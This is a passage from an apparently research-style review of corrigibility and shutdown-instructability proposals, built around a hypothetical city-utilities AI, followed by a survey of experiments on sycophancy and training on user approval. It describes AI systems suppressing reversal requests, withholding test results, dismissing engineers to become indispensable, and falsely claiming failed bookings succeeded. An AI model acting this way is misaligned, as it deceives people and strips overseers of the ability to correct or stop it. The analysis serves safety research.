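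The same thing can happen in the city. Suppose residents value a year of AI management at 5 if it goes well and −10 if it goes badly, and a year of city management at 0. Bad years have a probability of 0.40, and residents can recognise them by the brown water. If residents demand reversal in every bad year and the AI always complies, their expected utility is 0.60 × 5 = 3. The campaign from the running example then cuts the chance of a demand to 0.05, so residents put up with most of the bad years. Their expected utility falls to 3 − 0.35 × 10 = −0.5, which is worse than the 0 they would get if the city had never handed over its utilities, even though the AI still complies with every demand.

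### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt call an AI "shutdown instructable" if its policy π meets three conditions:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{obedience:}\quad & P^{\pi}\big(S=0\mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)\big)=1\\
\text{vigilance:}\quad & \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U\mid pa^H]<\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}\mid pa^H]\ \Rightarrow\ H=0\\
\text{caution:}\quad & \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}]\ \ge\ 0
\end{aligned}$$

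Here do(H = 0) means that a request to stop occurs regardless of what would normally lead people to make one. The term pa^H stands for what people know when they decide whether to ask, and U\_{S=0} is the utility they would get if the AI stopped.

An obedient AI would stop if people asked, even in situations where they never ask. The running example sets a weaker requirement, because its penalty, P(demand) × P(refusal), is only the probability that people ask and the AI carries on. Carey and Everitt call an AI obedient "on distribution" if this probability is zero, and an AI can achieve that by making sure nobody asks. Full obedience depends only on P(refusal). The AI in the running example is not fully obedient even with the way back open, because one demand in ten still goes unmet.

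People are vigilant if they ask the AI to stop whenever, given what they know, stopping would be better for them. Vigilance depends on how people behave, but the AI has to ensure it with probability 1. Someone who always asks is always vigilant, even when asking is unnecessary, so an AI could meet this condition by frightening residents into demanding reversal every year. Carey and Everitt accept that their definition allows an AI to manipulate people into being vigilant.

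Caution means that stopping the AI would do no net harm, measured from a neutral level of zero. Without this condition, the AI could avoid reversal by making itself indispensable. Suppose it dismisses the engineers, so that taking the utilities back would bring months of blackouts, worth −20 in any year. In a bad year, residents now face −10 with the AI or −20 without it. They are right not to ask for reversal, so they are still vigilant, and the AI would still obey if they asked. But their expected utility is 0.60 × 5 − 0.40 × 10 = −1. The AI is not cautious, because reversal is worth −20. To be cautious, it has to keep the engineers or provide something equally good.

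Similarly, *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that another proposal for making agents accept shutdown works only if the surrounding infrastructure can cope with the transition to a safe state. The AI in the previous section disabled its destroy button likewise because people had come to depend on its help.

Caution is measured on average, so an AI can count as cautious even if reversal would turn out badly in some years. Suppose AI management is worth 5 in good years and −3 in bad ones, while reversal is worth 3 in good years and −4 in bad ones. Reversal is then worth 0.60 × 3 − 0.40 × 4 = 0.2 on average, so the AI counts as cautious. But residents never have a reason to ask for reversal, because it is worth less than AI management in both kinds of year, and in bad years they get −3. A mandate to preserve options would need to require caution in every kind of year.

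### What the conditions guarantee

A shutdown instructable AI always gives people an expected utility of at least zero (Carey and Everitt's Proposition 6). When stopping would be better given what people know, vigilant people ask the AI to stop, and an obedient AI does. Otherwise, carrying on is at least as good as stopping. On average, people therefore do at least as well as they would if the AI always stopped, and caution ensures that always stopping has an expected utility of at least zero.

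This guarantee still allows an AI to manipulate people if it also benefits them enough. Carey and Everitt imagine an AI that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. People are better off overall, so they have no reason to stop it. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a related risk, that an agent that learns from corrections may gain by manipulating people into making amendments that remove barriers to a higher score. The city's AI might run the pumps very well while campaigning for looser water standards.

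Carey and Everitt write that a cautious AI that ensures vigilance cannot use threats, deception or withheld information to avoid shutdown, but their formula seems to allow some withholding. Suppose that one year in five is bad, with the original values of 5 for a good year and −10 for a bad one, and that residents can identify bad years only from the water tests. If the AI publishes the tests, residents demand reversal in bad years, and their expected utility is 0.80 × 5 = 4. If it never publishes them, every year looks the same to residents. Their expected utility under AI management is then 4 − 0.20 × 10 = 2, which is still better than reversal, so residents who never ask for reversal count as vigilant. The secrecy lowers their expected utility by 2 a year without breaking any of the three conditions. The council would need a separate rule about what residents are entitled to know.

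Another result concerns what happens when people change their minds, and that possibility is the main reason for keeping options open. Alexander Turner proposed "non-obstruction" to explain why people want corrigible systems. In Carey and Everitt's version, an AI is non-obstructive for a given change in people's values and behaviour if, after the change, they would do at least as well with the AI as they would if it had stopped.

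By their Theorem 14, an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change that preserves vigilance. A change preserves vigilance if people who were vigilant before it are still vigilant afterwards. Such people ask the AI to stop when their new values give them reason to, and an obedient AI stops, so it doesn't obstruct them. For the converse, suppose the AI would ignore some request. We can then imagine people who make that request and suffer enormously when the AI ignores it. Similarly, if people would fail to ask in some situation where they should, we can imagine values that make this mistake as harmful as we like. One failure of either kind is therefore enough to make the AI obstructive for somebody.

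An AI that always produces the right result can still fail this test. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask. It stops exactly when it should, so they call it "shutdown aligned". But if the user came to care only about the chatbot doing as they asked, the user would get a utility of −1, compared with 0 if the chatbot shut down. A city AI that ignored petitions because it could predict what residents wanted would have the same fault.

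The theorem's guarantee covers only changes that preserve vigilance. Residents who are content with the handover automatically count as vigilant, because they have nothing to ask for. If they later become wary, but by then have forgotten how to petition or think it is pointless, they are no longer vigilant and the guarantee doesn't apply. The AI could therefore let contented residents forget about the petition system and still meet all three conditions.

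### Four ways to build such an AI

Carey and Everitt compare three older methods for keeping people in control and propose a new one.

| Method | What the AI maximises | Incentive over requests | One failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Its ordinary reward, with compensation if people ask it to stop | No gain from making them rarer or more common, but it may gain from timing them | It pays nothing to stay ready for reversal |
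| Causal indifference | Its reward in an imagined case with no request plus its reward in one with a request | None over the request itself | It may manipulate people so that they don't resist in other ways |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | People's utility, which it has to infer | It gains from learning what people want | It may ignore a request that it considers mistaken |
| Constrained optimisation | Any reward, subject to obedience, vigilance and caution | The conditions limit how it can act on one | It needs to know people's true utility |

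Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines someone guarding an AI with a finger on a detonator. An AI that wants to survive has a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. Utility indifference removes this reason by balancing the AI's payoffs, as the right value of c did in the earlier shutdown-button example. In the general version of Soares and colleagues, an AI that has taken action a₁ and then receives a request gets its shutdown utility U\_S plus

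$$f(a_1)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid \text{no request};a_1]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid \text{request};a_1]$$

where U\_N is its ordinary utility. The AI then expects the same total whether or not people ask.

But Soares and colleagues prove that until a request arrives, such an AI behaves as if none ever will. It wouldn't accept even a slight inconvenience to make its construction machinery obey a shutdown command. In the running example, suppose the ordinary utility is the saving from closing the way back, and the penalty for refusal counts only after a request. The AI then has no reason to soothe the residents, but it still dismisses the engineers, which closes the way back and gains it 0.10.

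The AI may also gain by influencing when people ask for reversal. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that receives 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 on average. Suppose the agent builds an arm that presses its shutdown button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The agent's compensation for being shut down is based on those cases, so building the arm is worth 10. Similarly, the city's AI might provoke petitions after every drought, so that the years without petitions were all good ones.

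Causal indifference avoids this by having the AI imagine that something other than its own behaviour decides whether a request arrives. The AI maximises

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[R^N\mid \mathrm{do}(H=1)]+\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[R^S\mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)]$$

where R^N is its ordinary reward and R^S its reward for stopping properly. This is a path-specific objective with the request as the delicate variable. If R^N is the saving from closing the way back and R^S is minus the chance of refusal, keeping the way back scores −0.10 and closing it scores 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80, so the AI keeps the engineers. These are the scores that a fixed weight of w = 1 gave in the previous section, because imposing the request removes the chance of a demand from the calculation.

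Jessica Taylor describes two failures of this method in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*. The AI plans as if people's intentions did not affect whether the button is pressed, so it would accept foolish bets. It also plans for cases in which people press the button, nothing happens, and they try to stop the AI with bombs, which gives it a reason to psychologically manipulate people beforehand so that they don't resist. In the city, residents whose petition had disappeared might sue or stop paying their bills, so the AI would still have a reason to soothe them.

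Neither kind of indifference gives an AI a reason to keep people informed. Carey and Everitt prove that each can produce the behaviour they want, but only by assuming, among other things, that an indifferent AI leaves people vigilant. In their example of the manipulated overseer, the AI chooses manipulation under both methods, because that also increases its ordinary reward. If publishing the water tests reduced the city AI's reward by 0.001, it would stop publishing them, and any demands that residents then failed to make wouldn't affect its reward. Hudson's method, which rewards an AI as if it had refused an update, has a similar limit. In tests on navigation puzzles and on language models writing code, systems accepted shutdown and changes of goal while still performing well, but this doesn't ensure that people know when they should make a correction.

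Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) gives the AI a reason to listen to people. Like a direct learning agent, the AI tries to maximise a utility it can't observe and learns about it from what people do. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) shows how this can lead an AI to leave its off switch alone. Suppose the city's AI thinks there is a 0.40 chance that this is a bad year, and residents know whether it is. On average, carrying on regardless is worth −1, handing over the utilities is worth 0, and letting residents decide is worth 3, so the AI gains by doing what they ask.

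The AI's willingness to defer depends on how much it trusts people and how sure it is of itself. If residents make the wrong choice one time in ten, and the AI thinks there is only a 0.05 chance of a bad year, it expects 4.225 from obeying them and 4.25 from ignoring them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise draws on earlier work to argue that deference weakens if the person is irrational or the agent is overconfident, and that an agent with a good model of people's preferences can sometimes serve an imperfect person better by disobeying. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown.

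A programming error can remove the deference. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which the AI's reward function has a one-in-ten chance of containing a sign error that the AI doesn't know about. With the error, a dangerous action looks best to the AI whatever the person says, so it ignores the order to shut down. The person loses 50 in one game out of twenty, and no strategy gives them a positive expected result. If the designers hard-code the AI to obey the order, the person's expected result rises to 0.9. But if the AI can avoid the situations in which the order works, the losses return.

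CIRL doesn't rule out manipulation either. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, a person wants one of three things, and manipulation makes them ask for the next one on the list. An AI that expects this can manipulate the person, work out what they wanted and slightly increase its expected utility. If it is wrong about how the person responds, manipulation is worth −2/3, whereas leaving the person alone and doing as they ask is worth 2/3 either way. The city's AI might similarly run a campaign that it believed would remove seven out of eight petitions, then count each remaining petition as eight.

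Carey and Everitt's algorithm, constrained optimisation, lets the AI maximise any reward, but only with policies that meet all three conditions. If at least one such policy exists, the AI is shutdown instructable by definition. The difficulty is telling the AI what the conditions mean.

### Whose utility decides when people should ask?

Obedience requires the AI to understand what counts as stopping. Vigilance and caution also depend on people's true utility function. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that if designers had that function, they could build an AI to maximise it. Corrigibility was supposed to protect people from designers' mistakes in specifying the function.

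Shaping adds another difficulty because it can change the utility that the conditions refer to. Suppose a campaign persuades residents that only low bills matter, so that they now value a bad year of AI management at 1 instead of −10. They never ask for reversal, and by their new values they are right, since AI management is worth 0.60 × 5 + 0.40 × 1 = 3.4 on average. By their old values it is worth −1, and they should have asked in every bad year. Whether the AI has ensured their vigilance or destroyed it therefore depends on which values the conditions use.

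In the chatbot example, the AI doesn't change the person's underlying values, so this problem doesn't arise. If a diagram lets the AI change them, the formula as written uses the changed values, and the AI can meet the condition by changing people's values so that they have no complaints. The council could instead specify today's values, or the values people would have had under some default, but it would then face the same problems as when evaluators with those values supplied the score.

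Carey and Everitt suggest approximations that don't require complete knowledge of people's values. To support vigilance, AI advisers could debate a plan in front of the people judging it, or the AI could explain the plan's consequences while researchers inspect the AI's internal workings for signs of lying. To support caution, designers could penalise large or irreversible effects. These methods may fall short because the theorem requires vigilance with probability 1.

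The council could also look for lapses directly by choosing 500 residents at random, having independent engineers brief them fully, and comparing their demands with everyone else's. If 40% of the briefed residents wanted the utilities back and only 5% of the others did, the others would probably be missing something important. The comparison would detect false beliefs and missing information, but not a change in values, because residents who had learned to care only about their bills would still care only about them after the briefing.

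### Ranking safety above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) tries to define an AI's safety rules without a human utility function. It gives the AI five separate values, in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and doing its task. The higher values have enough weight that success at the task can't make up for a lie.

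For example, suppose the task reward runs from −10 to 10 with a weight of 1, the penalty for side effects runs from 0 to −1 with a weight of 50, and truthfulness is worth +1 or −1 with a weight of 60. A lie then lowers the total score by 120, while the most it could add through the task reward and the side-effect penalty is 20 + 50 = 70. Nayebi proves that in a one-step game, an optimal AI with suitable weights waits for approval, preserves the switch and tells no lies. If the AI has to learn these values from data, the chance of a violation has an upper bound proportional to the errors.

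The truthfulness value gives the AI a reason not to lie to people about whether to stop it, which indifference alone does not. But it only requires every message the AI sends to be true, so an AI that sends none fully satisfies it. Suppose tests show that the water is contaminated, and residents will demand reversal if they find out. Publishing the results and staying silent satisfy the truthfulness value equally. If the choice doesn't affect the other safety values, the AI decides by its task reward, and a reward that favours approval leads it to stay silent. The AI could also publish accurate but one-sided advertising and still satisfy the truthfulness value.

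Nayebi objects that Carey and Everitt's approach is hard to use because it assumes access to an explicit human utility baseline. The safety rules for Nayebi's AI don't refer to human utility, but the proof that people benefit from the AI relies on Carey and Everitt's Proposition 6 and assumes both vigilance and caution. The guarantee of benefit therefore still depends on people recognising when to stop the AI. Nayebi also proves that an AI can be corrigible and still leave people worse off, or benefit them without being corrigible.

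For longer interactions, Nayebi adds a "control meter", which rises as people lose control. The AI may not choose an action expected to raise the meter more than doing nothing would. This rule could cover shaping that builds up over years, but designers have to decide how much each action moves the meter. If they assigned no risk to customer letters, the meter wouldn't register a campaign the AI ran through those letters.

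### Is the problem as hard as it looks?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad argues that researchers have not yet shown that it is difficult to build a competent AI that people can shut down before it causes an existential catastrophe. An AI may prefer to keep running and still prefer to stop once someone asks, just as a dog may want to eat something but drop it on command. A request also gives the AI evidence that continuing could be disastrous. If the AI cares about people's preferences, their request gives it a further reason not to interfere with the shutdown button.

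This argument is about what an AI does after a request, since in Thorstad's model people may ask before the AI decides whether to interfere. The city's AI runs its campaign before anyone asks, at D₁ in Carey and Everitt's diagram, so it may never receive the evidence that would have changed its mind. Thorstad requires that an AI not try to prevent requests when its actions would lead to catastrophe, but leaves manipulation and deception more generally outside the paper's scope. Most requests to take back a water company wouldn't be warnings of catastrophe, so they would give the AI a weaker reason to stop.

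Thorstad and Nayebi also disagree about whether an AI may bring about its own shutdown. Nayebi's highest-priority value penalises an AI for switching itself off as much as for acting without approval. Thorstad drops the ban on encouraging shutdown. If the city's AI found that it had been adding too much chlorine, Nayebi's rules would let it say so truthfully and wait. They wouldn't require it to raise the alarm, though the value on avoiding irreversible effects might give it a reason to.

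Thorstad worries that pessimism about shutdown leads designers to accept too much of a "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance in return for safety. One method with such a tax trains agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In a small grid, an ordinary agent presses a button that gives it three more steps, and it collects two coins. An agent trained with this method presses the button only about half the time, so it collects fewer coins on average.

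That indifference also wouldn't protect the city's residents from a campaign. The training rewards an agent for making each available length equally likely. If a campaign were the only way to extend the AI's contract, an AI that had learned this perfectly would run the campaign about half the time.

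## What trained systems have done when scored by human approval

The incentives described so far come from diagrams and invented numbers, and a trained system need not act on them. No published experiment appears to have trained an AI to reduce requests for reversal, or to have measured such requests directly. The closest evidence comes from systems trained on people's approval, or on a simulation of it, and from experiments in which people talked to an AI for weeks. Much of this evidence concerns sycophancy, a language model's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them. Sycophancy counts as shaping only if it changes people's opinions, and it can earn a high score without doing so.

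### Language models trained on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows how quickly training on approval can go wrong. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. In most tasks, another copy of that model played the users and rated the answers from 1 to 10. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained the first model towards the best-rated sixteenth and away from the worst-rated sixteenth, then repeated the process. They compared the result with the original model.

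Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged simulated users who wanted to gamble or take drugs, and agreed with others about their political views, however extreme. These users had already made clear what they wanted to hear, so the model didn't have to change their minds.

Two other tasks come closer to shaping. In one, users were undecided about something risky, such as trying online bingo, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more of them went ahead. The simulation gave those users a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. In the other, the model had to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to rate the model poorly if it admitted this. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of wanting it, for example by asking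 whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

Talking users out of a booking is the closest behavior in this experiment to suppressing demand for reversal. The model couldn't meet the request, so it scored higher if the user dropped the request. The city's AI is in a similar position once it has made reversal impossible.

Williams and colleagues call these behaviours "feedback gaming". They reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to people, such as to their values, though they accept that the mathematics could describe their examples as either. Under the council's conditions, a false claim about a booking would be evaluator tampering even if it changed only one belief, and only briefly.

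Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding standard safety data, up to three quarters of the training set, did little to reduce harmful advice in the therapy task. In another attempt, a second language model removed harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about successful bookings in the booking task, but the trained model learned to discourage users from booking instead, which was harder for the filter to detect. A council that checked its AI's letters only for false statements might likewise get letters that persuade more subtly.

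When only 2% of the simulated therapy users would reward harmful advice, the model learned to identify them and gave everyone else sensible advice. It scored about the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. In another version, half the users were susceptible, but the model couldn't tell which half from their opening messages. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others. An AI trained on petitions might similarly concentrate on the residents who are easiest to soothe, and a survey of average opinion could easily miss this.

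None of this required the model to plan. The therapy conversations lasted a single turn, and the training made highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Williams and colleagues also tried training over up to ten steps, which would reward planning more, but the training was unstable and harm did not increase significantly. When they let a trained model reason before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect what produces the answer, so it is weak evidence that the model intended to manipulate anyone.

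The experiment's main weakness is that its users are simulated. When one drops a booking, a language model has predicted that a person would, and real people might be more stubborn. The researchers cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on feedback can teach models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. That study makes the experiment's finding of deception more credible, but it doesn't show that training can teach a model to change what people want.

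### Short-horizon training with far-sighted approval

The short-horizon method in *MONA* gives a system credit for an overseer's forecast of its current action's later effects, not for the effects themselves. *MONA* compares this method with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same rewards. The first two tasks below used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, and the third used a simple agent on a grid.

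| Task | What earned reward | Result of ordinary training | Result of short-horizon training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Correct tests, then a program that passes them | Correct but trivial tests, and programs that did badly on better tests | Lower measured reward but better programs |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | No mention of nationality, then a correct decision | Summaries that conveyed nationality through their tone | Decisions that did not depend on nationality |
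| Push one block into a hole that a camera watches | 1 for each block in the hole | One block in front of the camera, then both blocks in the hole | One block in the hole |

In the loan data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time, so a model could score higher by relying on nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinarily trained model performed much worse and the other model was unaffected.

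None of these tasks involved changing anyone's opinions. The programming task is the most relevant to the city because the model's first step sets the standard for its second. Ordinary training led the model to set an easy standard, much as the city's AI might encourage residents to demand less before it dismissed the engineers. But changing a city's opinions takes much more work than writing an easy test, which a model can do in seconds.

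In the two-year version of the running example, the AI gained from its first-year campaigning only in the second year. A short-horizon AI would therefore campaign only if the council approved of the campaigning.

The council would have to base its approval on its own forecast. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement of each summary with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision. The model in training learned to influence the frozen copy by hinting at nationality, and the cheating returned. Similarly, if the council waited to see next year's petitions before approving this year's letters, the AI would again have a reason to campaign.

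Short-horizon training also does not prevent manipulation that pays off within a single step, as the campaign does in the single-round example. The harmful therapy advice paid off this way too, since the model was rated after one answer. *MONA* acknowledges that its method cannot solve sycophancy and that an agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever approves its current step. The AI could therefore aim its campaign at the council members themselves.

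### Approval from real users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

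Before the release, OpenAI compared the update with the existing model in a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like the update. Results from its standard tests also looked good, although some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' positive response. It completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

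This is evidence that real approval can push a widely used model towards telling people what they like to hear. It isn't evidence of shaping, because OpenAI did not report measuring whether users' opinions or standards had changed. OpenAI also gave no figure for the increase in sycophancy, and the update combined several changes, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

The episode shows that approval is a poor substitute for reversal demand. Users in the trial approved of the update, but within days OpenAI wanted to reverse it. OpenAI still had the earlier version, so the full rollback took only about 24 hours.

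In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help if people soon tire of flattery. But users who report their satisfaction after six months have spent that time talking to the model, which may have influenced what satisfies them, so the change moves towards a future-reward objective. Alice, for example, ended up satisfied with her fast food, so she would have given her assistant excellent long-term ratings.

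Later data from another company also show that people can approve of conversations that may harm them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs, lead them to hand over moral judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got more thumbs-up ratings than average. A model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers did not reliably give risky ones lower scores.

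Some of these users did appear to change. In one group of about 50 cases, people adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and some then ended relationships or took other serious steps. Most said they still believed the theories and expressed no regret. In another group of about 50, people sent personal messages that Claude had drafted, and many regretted it immediately. A count of undo requests would probably include the second group but miss the first, just as it would miss Bob after his conversion. The contrast is only suggestive, because Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only when users expressed it in the same conversation. Their data also can't show that training on approval caused Claude's behaviour.

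### Do repeated conversations change people?

Three recent sets of experiments tested whether talking to an AI changes what people want from it. The researchers chose how the AI behaved rather than training it on participants' approval. The results are therefore evidence about the arrow from the AI's actions to the evaluator state, but not about whether an AI would learn to exploit that influence.

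Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a language model's internal activity to make the model more or less friendly and personal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions for four weeks. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had Americans discuss personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model for three weeks. The trial had 1,364 participants, including a group with no AI. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, compared short conversations with an AI and with a human stranger. They also worked with OpenAI to run a 28-day study of 981 ChatGPT users.

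| Experience | Comparison | Difference afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes with an AI about an emotional event (Shi and colleagues) | Five minutes with a stranger | 70.1% would choose an AI next time, against 45.5% |
| Daily personal conversations with ChatGPT (Shi and colleagues) | Daily conversations on impersonal topics | Share choosing AI for personal matters rose 11.6 points, against a fall of 1.2 |
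| Twelve conversations with a sycophantic model (Ibrahim and colleagues) | A neutral model | Preference for advice from friends and family over AI was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale |
| Weekday conversations with a friendly, personal model (Kirk and colleagues) | A cold, formal model | Wish for future AI companionship was 5.8 points higher out of 100 |

Some of these changes may be ordinary learning. In the five-minute experiment, people who had asked for a human but got an AI found it more supportive than they had expected, so they had reason to choose it again. The results for the sycophantic model are harder to explain this way. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people rated it much higher than the neutral model for recognising their strengths, but no better for practical advice and new perspectives. It came closer to rivalling friends and family largely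 because it made people feel understood.

That matters for reversal because friends and family are often the people who suggest a change of course. After one conversation with the sycophantic model, participants felt more strongly that they had talked their problem through enough, and expected that making someone close to them understand it would take more effort. Both effects were small. Over the three weeks, participants who used the sycophantic model became less satisfied with their social lives than those who used the neutral model, but did not spend measurably less time with other people.

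The four-week trial comes closest to measuring whether people become reluctant to leave. In the first session, participants found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same period, participants became sadder about conversations ending, and their sadness grew faster with the friendlier versions. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The friendlier versions produced roughly one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people who used them.

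People may therefore keep an arrangement even as they rate it less and less highly. A council that saw few petitions might conclude that residents were content with the service, when they had become attached to it or dependent on it. But sadness at the end of a conversation doesn't show that people would refuse to switch, and Kirk and colleagues didn't test how many participants would take a better replacement if offered one.

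An AI trained on ratings might produce this attachment without aiming for it. In the same trial, moderately friendly versions were both the most engaging and the most likely to create attachment, so training that made an AI more engaging would probably also make attachment more likely. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic model. In the 28-day ChatGPT study, people whose conversations contained more validation of their feelings were more likely to choose AI for personal matters afterwards, though this is only a correlation.

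To measure reversal demand, researchers could have an AI manage something modest for volunteers, such as a shared household budget, and give them an easy way to take back control. They could train one version to reduce requests to take back control and another to manage the money well. If both managed the money equally well but the first received fewer requests, the researchers could tell all the volunteers exactly what their AI had done and offer the choice again. If the difference disappeared, the first AI had probably suppressed requests by keeping people misinformed. If it remained, the AI might have changed what people wanted, and the volunteers would probably say they were happy with the arrangement.
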